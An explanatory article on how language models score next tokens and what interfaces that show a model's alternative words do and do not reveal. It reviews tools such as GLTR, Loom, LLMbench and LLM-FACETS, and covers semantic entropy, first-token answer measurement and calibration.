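# Showing Users the Alternatives a Language Model Considered: What It Reveals and Its Limits

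## How a language model picks each word, and what "considered" means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate routine then draws one of those pieces, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. People who use chat products such as ChatGPT normally see only the finished answer. Some interfaces also let the user click on a word to see other words that had a high probability at that spot, or the text that would have followed from one of them.

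The case for showing users alternatives starts with the problems of showing only one answer. *Beyond One Output* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing many answers to one question, cites an earlier finding by Swoopes and colleagues that a single response encourages undue trust and makes the model seem more like a person, while several responses help people see that it works by probabilities. Many developers and researchers say these displays show the alternatives the model "considered". Whether that is the right word depends on how a model picks the next word in a text, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

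### From text to scores

Models read and write in tokens. In English, a token may be a single character, a whole word or something in between, according to *Advanced usage*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool that teaches newcomers how these models work, gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which has three words but four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". A person who clicks on a word may therefore be clicking on only part of one, and the alternatives shown at "em" are alternatives to those two letters. Emoji can split too, so *onPanda* (2026), a tool for correcting a model's answers token by token, groups tokens into readable units before showing them.

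Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The network converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position, and a smaller network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens it can write. A vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter.

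A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every figure positive, and dividing by the sum makes the figures add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens. The text so far is "The soup was", and the logits are 2 for "hot", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "green". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "hot" is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5 each logit doubles before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the tokens.

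| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1, top two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| cold | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| green | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.02 | 0 |

A temperature above 1 instead flattens the distribution, so at 2 the three probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature only rescales the logits, though people often call it a "creativity" setting. Cho and colleagues built their tool partly to correct that habit.

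The fourth column gives log probabilities, or logprobs, which is how companies that sell access to models report these figures. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so certainty is 0 and one chance in ten is about −2.3. Logprobs are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, as the software firm Scott Logic's *…or what I should have known before I jumped in* (2021) explains. If "hot" has a logprob of −0.41 and the token after it has −1.61 (a probability of 0.20), the pair has a logprob of −2.02, or a probability of about 0.13.

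One more quantity sums up the whole distribution. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. In the soup example, the entropy is about 1.2 bits at temperature 1, not far below the 1.58 bits of three equally likely tokens, and about 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5. A display that receives only the top few tokens cannot compute the entropy properly. If it received only "hot" and "cold" and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, it would compute 0.84 bits instead of the full distribution's 1.2.

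### From scores to a word

The model is a function, so in principle the same text gives the same scores every time. The randomness comes afterwards, when the sampler, a routine outside the network, draws a token.

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which always takes the token with the highest probability. Temperature 0 means the same thing in practice, though the formula would divide by zero. Plain random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "green" would turn up about one time in eleven. Both extremes can produce bad text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns that speak English. A search for high-probability text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while plain sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the gibberish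 to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens. Each is very improbable, but together they have enough probability that sampling occasionally picks one and the text stops making sense.

The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales those that remain. With k = 2, the toy model can only choose "hot" (0.73) or "cold" (0.27), as in the table's last column. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept depends on the distribution. With p = 0.8, the toy model keeps two tokens at temperature 1 but only "hot" at temperature 0.5, where "hot" alone passes the threshold. Holtzman and colleagues objected to a fixed k because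 a small k discards good words where many would fit, and a large k lets in bad ones where only a few do.

In top-k sampling, k is the number of tokens the sampler may draw from, whereas in a list of top-k alternatives, k is only the number of rows shown. In a classroom exercise from the University of Southern California (USC, 2026), students leave a control labelled Top-K at 50 and look at a list of ten candidates. If that control filters the draw, as its name normally implies, the list leaves out forty tokens that the sampler could pick.

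### Which probabilities a display shows

A list can also show tokens that the sampler could never have drawn. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) includes an example in which a model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut, the list gives "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. But the code sets the temperature to 0, so the sampler always picks the top token and had no chance of drawing "Sports". The percentages come from the model's scores before temperature is applied, and would have been 100 and 0 if OpenAI had computed them afterward.

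Other software lets whoever runs it choose between raw and processed logprobs. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns raw logprobs by default, calculated before temperature, penalties and filters are applied. Its documentation warns that these do not reflect the probabilities the sampler uses. A different setting returns logprobs calculated after all of those steps.

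In the soup example, "cold" has a probability of 24% in the raw list and 12% in the processed list at temperature 0.5. With greedy choice, it has no chance of being picked. The raw figure describes what the network computed and is better for comparing two models. The processed figure is the chance that "cold" appears on the screen. If a display does not label its figures, users have to guess which kind they are seeing, and most will probably assume they are processed.

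### What "considered" can mean

The word "considered" is common in the field. OpenAI's guide says that logprobs let users "explore alternative responses the model considered". Berry's *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a browser workbench for the close reading of model answers, refers to "the top-k alternatives the model considered at each position". *LogitScope* (2026), which presents a tool for charting a model's uncertainty, uses almost the same phrase. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025), which announces logprobs for Google's Gemini models, goes further and promises "unprecedented insight into the model's reasoning".

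The word "considered" is harmless in two technical senses. Holtzman and colleagues use it for the tokens that survive the filter in nucleus sampling, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) uses it the same way. In *generAItor*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024) use it for beam search. This algorithm does compare rival texts, since it keeps several partial texts going at once, extends each, and drops those with the lowest total probability. Both senses describe the routine around the network rather than the network itself.

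The everyday sense of "considered" is stronger. Someone who considered the fish and then ordered the steak had both in mind, compared them, and turned one down for a reason. The model scored "hot", "cold" and "green" in a single pass of computation and the sampler then drew one, so an alternatives list doesn't record that kind of deliberation. The softmax also gives every token some probability above zero. If having a score counted as being considered, the model would have considered its entire vocabulary at every step. The provider sets the list's maximum length. OpenAI's 2023 guide allowed up to five alternatives per position and Google's 2025 announcement allowed up to twenty, but the model does no extra computation for the longer list.

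It would also be odd to say that the model weighed up and rejected some of the alternatives that appear in real lists. In OpenAI's example, the runner-up to "Technology" for a headline about a new smartphone is "Technology" again, presumably a variant that differs by a space. For a headline about a mayor, the runner-up to "Politics" is "Polit".

A list of alternatives shows how a given model scores the possible next tokens after a given text, whether or not that model wrote the text. The clearest evidence comes from text that no model wrote. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) presented *GLTR*, a tool for spotting machine-written text that can list a model's top five predictions at any word of any passage. They ran it on a New York Times article, and GPT-2 produced predictions for every position. A journalist wrote the article, so these predictions were not alternatives that GPT-2 had considered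 while writing it. *onPanda* similarly lets a user paste in any text, or switch models, and see the current model's figures for every token.

"Considered" is still partly accurate. When the list comes from the model that wrote the answer, with figures from the same run, it shows how the model scored the options as it wrote. "Cold" had about one chance in four at temperature 1, and a different random number would have selected it. Asking a model afterwards what else it might have written gives weaker evidence. The network's layers may also represent several candidate words or plans that compete in some way, but the list contains only the output of the last step, so it can't show whether this happens. "Scored" would be a safer word than "considered", and it is fair to say that the model "could have written" any token inside the filter.

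There is a further catch, and it concerns how the lists along a sentence fit together. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each of them conditional on everything before it:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_i P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

If the sampler drew "hot", the next list shows what could follow "The soup was hot", not what could follow "The soup was cold". A reader who swaps in the second-ranked word at several places in an answer is therefore building a sentence for which the lists give no probability. The tools account for this by continuing from the changed word. When an annotator clicks on a candidate in *onPanda*, the program keeps everything before that point, discards everything after it, and has the model continue from the corrected text. *TokenScope* (2026), which inspects models that write code, starts a new branch from the chosen token and keeps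 the branches in a graph.

### Three displays

That click takes the user from the list of alternatives to a preview. The list shows the k most probable tokens at one position, usually with their probabilities. The preview shows text that the model generates after one of those alternatives. If the user chooses "cold", for example, the story might continue with the diner calling the waiter. This is one sample of how the text could continue after that word, and a second preview from the same word may well differ.

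Resampling takes many such samples and counts how they end. Suppose the outcome of interest is whether the diner sends the soup back, and that this happens in 10% of continuations after "hot", 80% after "cold" and 50% after "green". The overall chance at temperature 1 is then

0.67 × 0.10 + 0.24 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.50 ≈ 0.31

The alternatives list doesn't show this 31%, because it has no information about endings. A single preview after "cold" would most likely show the diner sending the soup back, even though the diner keeps it in more than two thirds of all versions. The chance that the diner sends it back also depends on the sampler's settings. It falls to about 19% if the first word is drawn at temperature 0.5 and the three rates stay the same.

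Resampling only estimates how often an answer comes up. With 100 continuations and a true rate of 31%, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100), or a little under 5 percentage points. With ten continuations, it is nearly 15. Resampling is unnecessary when the whole answer is a single token, such as a score or a yes or no. The token's listed probability should then roughly match how often that answer would come up over many identical queries, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes. This assumes that the sampler draws from the same distribution that the list shows. For longer answers, the listed probabilities can differ greatly from the resampled frequencies.

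A display or explanation is faithful when it correctly represents the process that produced the output. It can be clear, plausible and useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because a strict yes-or-no standard may be one that no explanation can meet. This approach suits lists of alternatives. A list of processed probabilities represents the draw of one token about as faithfully as a display can. It is a much less faithful account of why the model gave the answer it did, because it leaves out everything that went into the scores.

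### GLTR, the Playground and Loom

Researchers were visualising a model's candidates years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Spinner and colleagues mention several earlier systems that display the tree of texts in a beam search, including Seq2Seq-Vis from 2018. A year later, GLTR brought next-word probabilities to a wider public, and its demo received 30,000 page views in the first month. It colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Machine-written text of the time was mostly green and yellow, with less red and purple than human writing. Gehrmann and colleagues tested the colours on 35 students, whose accuracy at telling real texts from generated ones rose from 54% to 72%. That result applies to detecting text from the generators of 2019, and does not show that the colours helped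 anyone understand how a model arrives at a word.

OpenAI put a similar view into its Playground, a web page for trying out GPT-3, its 2020 model. A setting called "Show probabilities" coloured each token by how likely it had been, and users could choose between the most likely tokens, the least likely ones and the full spectrum. *OpenAI Playground Settings*, a copy of the page's help text, describes the setting only as a way to debug an output or "see alternative options for a token". In *Accessing probabilities of all tokens in a response*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an early user called saahil asked how to get the top five options for a position through the programming interface, since the Playground already showed them. A university exercise in Calvin Data Science's *Exploring Language Models* has students ask the model for a joke and then switch on the full spectrum. The option has since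 disappeared from the Playground, according to an undated notice in Zero To Mastery's *Word Guessing Machines?*, an online lesson that had relied on it.

Loom, which the pseudonymous writer janus introduced in 2021, was a tool for writing fiction with GPT-3. janus thought of a language model as generating branching possible texts, so the program treats a story as a tree. The code page, socketteer's *loom*, lists a command that generates any number of continuations from one point, so the writer can keep the best and continue from there. Other commands step through the "counterfactual" tokens at a chosen position and apply the change. Another mode plots the possible continuations as blocks, and the writer can zoom in on one block to plot what might follow it.

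## LLMbench: reading the alternatives behind two answers

LLMbench uses a model's alternatives for literary criticism, whereas Loom used them for writing fiction. Berry, of the University of Sussex, described the tool in April 2026. It sends one question to two models and shows their answers side by side. Berry wanted a tool for people who read the answers closely, as a scholar reads a primary source. Most software for comparing models instead ranks them by win rates or user ratings.

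A button labelled "Probs" colours the tokens in both answers by probability. Tokens with a probability above roughly 70% stay plain, and less probable ones get a background that runs from pale yellow through orange to deep red as probability falls. Clicking a token opens a panel with its probability, the entropy at that position and the most probable alternatives.

### The twenty-sixth token

Berry asks Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o about *Cybernetics and Ghosts*, a 1967 lecture by the Italian novelist Italo Calvino, and its relevance for AI today. Berry then compares the token at position 26 in each answer. Gemini had written that the essay explores the intersection of humanity and technology, "particularly", and the next token was "concerning". GPT-4o had just written that the lecture was given at the University of Turin, and the next token was "and".

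| Rank | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Probability | GPT-4o | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 15.11% | and (written) | 49.27% |
| 2 | through | 13.91% | full stop | 37.19% |
| 3 | in | 12.80% | as | 8.17% |
| 4 | concerning (written) | 11.76% | comma | 4.73% |
| 5 | themes | 11.76% | during | 0.36% |
| | all other tokens | 34.66% | all other tokens | 0.28% |
| | entropy shown | 2.315 bits | entropy shown | 1.567 bits |

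Gemini's word ranked fourth on its list, tied with the fifth. If the sampler drew in proportion to these figures, it would have picked a different word nearly nine times in ten. GPT-4o gave most of its probability to either continuing the sentence with "and" or ending it. Berry puts the odds of continuing at roughly two to one, though the listed figures give about 1.7 to one.

Berry's case for showing all this starts from how people read. A critic can assume the poet chose every word of a poem and ask what each choice means. Anyone who reads a model's answer that way treats "concerning" as the inevitable word at position 26, when the same opening would usually have led to a different one. Both finished answers are fluent, and a reader cannot tell that one passed through a near tie between five words and the other through something closer to an even choice between two. Berry calls such an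 answer a text that "could have been otherwise" and proposes reading it like a variorum edition, which prints the variants of a work together.

The argument is sound at the level of words, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside the network. In practice, a critic who quotes Gemini's phrasing as evidence of how Gemini "sees" Calvino should know that the word in question had less than a one-in-eight chance of being chosen.

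Berry writes that a different word at position 26 would have altered the shape of the argument as well as the phrasing, but did not generate a continuation from "the" or "through" to check. By Berry's own reading, "through" would have left the meaning roughly the same. Berry also grants that high entropy can come from a real fork in the argument, a grammatical decision, a habitual hedge or an arbitrary choice among near-synonyms. The list of alternatives looks much the same in all four cases, so the reader has to judge which one applies.

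### The same lesson in a classroom

A live model makes it easy to teach that a text could have been different. In USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?*, the exercise with the Top-K control, students use TinyLlama, a small open model. They first compare the ten most probable continuations of "The most important thing about education is" with those of "The capital of France is", where one candidate dominates. Then they have the model extend "A university should" by fifteen tokens, click on a word and pick another from its list. The program writes a new ending below the old one. After a few rounds, students are unlikely to still think the first sentence was the only one the model could have produced.

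Like any list of alternatives, the display can't show whether the network had represented a later word in advance. It therefore can't support the exercise's conclusion that the coherence of a sentence is "an effect of chaining, not evidence of a plan". USC's *Alternative AI Futures*, which describes the workshop series, likewise says that students will observe "firsthand that the model does not compose or deliberate".

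A more mundane problem is that the exercise sheet for USC's *LLM Token Prediction Explorer* (2026) describes the colours differently from the tool's instructions. The sheet says that darker, warmer colours mark words the model was confident about and lighter, cooler colours mark the rest, but the instructions give dark green for high confidence and orange for low. Orange is the warmer of the two, so a student who trusts the sheet may read the scale backwards. The materials include no measure of what students learn, so this mistake could easily go unnoticed.

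Calvin University's *AI/ML Handout* (2026) is more careful. It has students find a position in a story where several tokens have similar probabilities, and then consider whether those options are "genuinely different directions for the story" or variations on the same kind of continuation. Berry left that question open at position 26, and students can begin to answer it by trying out the options.

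### An entropy computed from five tokens

LLMbench's entropy figure for Gemini is too low, for the same reason as the 0.84 bits in the soup example. The five listed tokens hold 65.34% of the probability, and rescaling them to 100% gives the 2.315 bits shown on the screen. Five tokens can give at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so Gemini's figure is almost at the maximum. A position with a hundred equally likely words would show about the same figure.

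*logprobe 0.1.0*, the documentation of a program that checks logprob data, warns that most tools make this mistake of presenting the entropy of a rescaled list as the actual value. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in machine-transcribed text, uses a better method that treats all the unlisted tokens as one extra option. That gives 2.44 bits here, which is still too low. No unlisted token can be more probable than the fifth on the list, so the missing 34.66% must cover at least three tokens, and the true entropy is at least 2.99 bits.

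GPT-4o's figure rises only slightly, to about 1.6 bits, because its five tokens hold 99.72% of the probability. The two models therefore differ by at least 1.3 bits at this position, although the displayed figures differ by only 0.75. Longer lists mostly solve this problem. In *HALT* (2026), which uses logprobs to detect false statements, the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models.

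### Which answer the alternatives belong to

When a user switches on the colours in LLMbench, the tool sends the question to the model again, because the first response did not include logprobs. The colours therefore show the probabilities for the second answer, which may be quite different from the first. When Berry put the Calvino question to Gemini five times, the answers shared on average only 42.4% of their words. In a separate run, the token at position 26 was "intersects", with a probability of 1.63%.

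The worked example suggests that the panel shows the new answer, since the sentence Berry quotes from Gemini contains "concerning", the token the panel marks as chosen. In that case the colours match the words on the screen, but the answer the user first read, and may have wanted to understand, is gone. If the panel kept the old answer instead, the colours would be wrong from the first word where the two answers differ. To see how close a particular sentence came to being different, a user needs the probabilities from the run that produced it.

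*TokenScope* runs the model itself and stores the probabilities at every step while it generates the text, so the alternatives belong to the answer on display. Clicking a token in its July 2026 version opens a sidebar with the token's probability, the entropy, five alternatives and the margin confidence, which is the gap between the two most probable tokens. According to its definition, this gap reflects "local decisiveness rather than absolute correctness", which is a useful warning for a number labelled confidence. At position 26 the margin would be 1.2 percentage points for Gemini and 12 for GPT-4o.

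Even so, *TokenScope*'s example weakens the claim that the text could have been otherwise. A small Qwen model completes the first line of a sorting function, and the user replaces the word "return" with "print" to start a new branch. The model decoded greedily, always picking the most likely token, so the original run could not have written "print" there. *TokenScope* comes with a walkthrough and a screencast, but no test of whether programmers understand the panel.

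### What LLMbench's buttons count

Above the coloured answers, LLMbench has three buttons that jump to notable positions, each with a count. For the Calvino answers, the counts are 399 for "Uncertain", 174 for "Forks" and 281 for "Diverge".

Berry describes the first button, "Uncertain", as leading to the positions with the highest entropy, where no single token was clearly favoured. But its count of 399 is the length of Gemini's whole answer in tokens, so it includes positions where one token was nearly certain and doesn't measure how often Gemini was unsure. "Forks", which Berry describes as the looser test, finds only 174. Most likely, "Uncertain" sorts all the positions by entropy and steps through them, which is still useful because the first few jumps go to the widest spreads.

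"Forks" selects tokens whose own probability was below 70%. These include positions with several close candidates and positions where the sampler drew a rare token although another was strongly favoured. A low-probability token is not necessarily a forking token in the sense of one whose replacement greatly changes the final answers.

"Diverge" counts the positions at which the two answers have different tokens. GPT-4o's answer is 287 tokens long, so 281 is nearly every position that exists in both answers. After the answers first differ, their fiftieth tokens, for example, are in unrelated sentences and would match mostly by chance. The models also split text into tokens differently. Berry acknowledges both points, and finds it interesting in itself that the same position falls at such different moments in the two answers.

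The same difficulty affects the comparison of entropies. Gemini's distribution at position 26 follows the word "particularly", which many different words can follow. GPT-4o's follows the name of a university, after which a sentence often ends or continues with "and". The entropies therefore don't show that Gemini was less sure about Calvino than GPT-4o. Given GPT-4o's opening, Gemini might have distributed its probability similarly. A fair comparison would give both models the same preceding text, which a user of onPanda can do by switching models.

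Berry says on the tool's web page that it is in active use for teaching and research, which at least shows that people find it worth using. Berry reports no test of how they read it, and might think one unnecessary, since in the article Berry calls the results interpretive readings and not measurements. That would be a reason not to test how readers interpret "concerning", but not a reason to skip testing whether they misread a count.

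### Five colours and the word "guessing"

Displays of this kind can have modest uses. Schultheis and John's *Llama-Annotate* presented an earlier one partly as a context-aware spellchecker. This is a sensible use because the writer can see at a glance whether a flagged word is a typo.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a more ambitious use, presenting a tool for people who have to audit AI systems, including compliance officers who cannot program. The tool colours each token by its probability, with dark green for 80% or more, light green from 60%, yellow from 40%, orange from 20%, and red for anything lower. Hovering over a token shows its log probability and alternatives. Lucas and colleagues write that auditors who don't know the mathematics can "immediately identify when a model is 'guessing'".

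On this scale "concerning" would be red and GPT-4o's "and" would be yellow. Any word in the position of "concerning" would have been red, because even Gemini's most probable candidate there, "the", had only 15.11%. An auditor who took red as a sign of guessing would stop to check a preposition that makes no claim about Calvino. Low probability does not necessarily mean that a model is guessing, because it may be dividing its probability among several ways of saying the same thing.

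Lucas and colleagues are more cautious in their recommendations than in their claim about auditors. They suggest the probability colours only to technical experts, and other measures to domain experts and compliance officers. Only one of their three invented example users, a software developer, looks at the colours. The developer finds that a false phrase in a legal summary is orange and takes this as confirmation that the model was uncertain. Because the case is invented, it can't show how often false phrases are orange, or how often orange phrases are false.

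The same example shows how easily people misread scores. Another of the tool's measures gives the share of an answer's claims that the source documents support, so a score of 0.6 means that three in five claims are supported. Lucas and colleagues mistakenly write that it means three in five are unsupported.

The LLMbench paper reports 267 checks on the software's calculations and acknowledges that there have not yet been formal user studies with domain experts or compliance officers. It also warns that a low-probability token from GPT-4o does not mean the same thing as one from a smaller model, but the five colours have the same cut-offs for every model.

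## One answer in several wordings: why a word's probability is not confidence in a claim

Colours can be misleading on words that state facts, just as they can on a preposition like "concerning", because a model can usually word the same fact in several ways.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a toy model can give only four answers.

| Complete answer | Probability of the answer | Probability shown at the city's name |
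|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| The capital of France is Rome | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The model answers Paris 85% of the time, but a user who clicks on the city never sees that figure. As a first word, "Paris" has a probability of 0.40, because the model might have started with "It's" or "The" instead. After "It's", its probability is 1.00, because no other city can follow. Answers that begin "The capital of France is" have a total probability of 0.35, and Paris accounts for 0.20 of that, so the user sees 0.57. The same claim can therefore appear with three different probabilities, and the wrong answer in the full sentence, at 0.43, looks slightly more certain than the correct one-word answer.

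Entropy has the same problem. Over the four wordings it is

0.40 × 1.32 + 0.25 × 2.00 + 0.20 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 ≈ 1.90 bits

which is close to the 2 bits of four equally likely answers. Adding up the three Paris answers first leaves two meanings, at 0.85 and 0.15, and an entropy of only 0.61 bits. The other 1.29 bits come entirely from the choice of phrasing.

### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. A surface form is a particular string of words, as opposed to the idea it expresses. One example in the paper is a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use: a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. People choose the whirlpool bath. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is not an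 option. Because "whirlpool bath" is also a rare phrase, it can receive less of the remaining probability than "puddle".

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | a short neutral prompt)

GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". Dividing each probability by the phrase's probability after "because" alone reversed the order. The uncorrected probability also depended heavily on wording. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the logprob from about −16 to −20, making the phrase about 55 times less probable, though it explains the closing just as well.

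With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on an easier set from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues also tried removing competition between wordings by having the model score the same sentence after each option. If competition caused most of the errors, accuracy without the correction should have risen. It rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest. Wordings clearly do compete, but this test doesn't show how many wrong choices that explains.

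*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings cannot change which option wins if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30. The unlisted strings share the remaining 0.15, so even if every one of them were a paraphrase of the second option, it would reach only 0.45. The first option would still win, but its total probability across all wordings could be anything from 0.55 to 0.70.

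### Measuring entropy over meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned the Paris calculation into a method that works on real answers. They called the result semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. It reads each answer together with the question, since "Paris" alone asserts nothing. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

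SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of group c.

A useful uncertainty score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ones give 1. For OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage. Counting the different meanings among ten answers did almost as well on the trivia, at 0.79. When OPT was wrong, its ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it was right.

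Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with six newer models and five sets of questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They aimed to detect one kind of error, confabulation, which they define as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. A simpler version of the method ignores token probabilities. It resamples the answer, groups the results by meaning and counts the answers in each group, and it performed about as well.

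Sorting answers by meaning can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Whether two such answers should count as the same depends on what the user wanted to know.

### When the model repeats a mistake

If all ten answers wrongly give Rome, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit, and later work suggests that it matters a lot. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when every sample had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

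Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared a model's greedy answer to a question with fifteen sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

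Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result is nearly true by definition, because the experiment selected errors on which the samples agreed. The results for token probabilities are more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a self-consistent error if the model gives its repeated answer a low probability. Tan and colleagues found little sign of this. For scores based on token probabilities, AUROC fell from a range of 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent errors to a range of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. This makes sense, since a model will seldom repeat an answer sixteen times unless the words that carry its meaning are probable.

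A user who doubts a fluent, stable answer will probably learn more by asking a second model than by opening the list of alternatives. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes what looks like the opposite case. A very small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits. The paper concludes that the model was confident about the token and unsure about the answer. But when the answer is a single letter, the token is the answer, and a distribution with no entropy cannot produce four different letters in five draws. The two figures must come from different distributions, perhaps because the settings or the prompt changed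 between them, and probabilities reported without that information can mislead researchers as well as users.

### The first token and the written answer

Researchers often test models with multiple-choice questions, and many take the model's choice to be whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the model then writes the same choice. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten orders. They then trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in the written reply.

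The two methods disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and as little as 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, disagreement ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. That Llama 2 model's accuracy on MMLU was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by its first tokens.

Many of the mismatches were refusals. In others the model opened with a word such as "Sure", so the first-token measure compared the letters' probabilities at a position where the model was unlikely to write any letter. The two measures also differed when the prompt included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C". The largest Llama 2's first-token choice was then C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

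Even when the first token is an option letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" matches an option but is only an article. Output prefilling addresses this by writing the opening words of the reply for the model, so that the option has to come next. Numeric answers have another problem, which *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls a first-token collision. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", the probability of "4" also includes every other answer that starts with that token.

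Even when one first token is far more probable than the rest, the others may lead to equally good answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) had models begin an answer with each of their twenty most probable first tokens and then complete it. Gemma4-31B-it, a recent open-weight model from Google, gave nearly all its probability to one token, but its answers were about equally likely to be correct whichever token it started from, so an improbable first word was little evidence of an error. The ranking was more informative in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its answers were correct 70% of the time after the first-ranked token and 55% after the twentieth.

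### Calibration

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 questions. If about 70 of those answers are right, and its other probabilities match their results equally well, the model is calibrated. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one answer can't show it. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. One that gave 0.25 to every option on a balanced four-option test would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would never favor the right answer.

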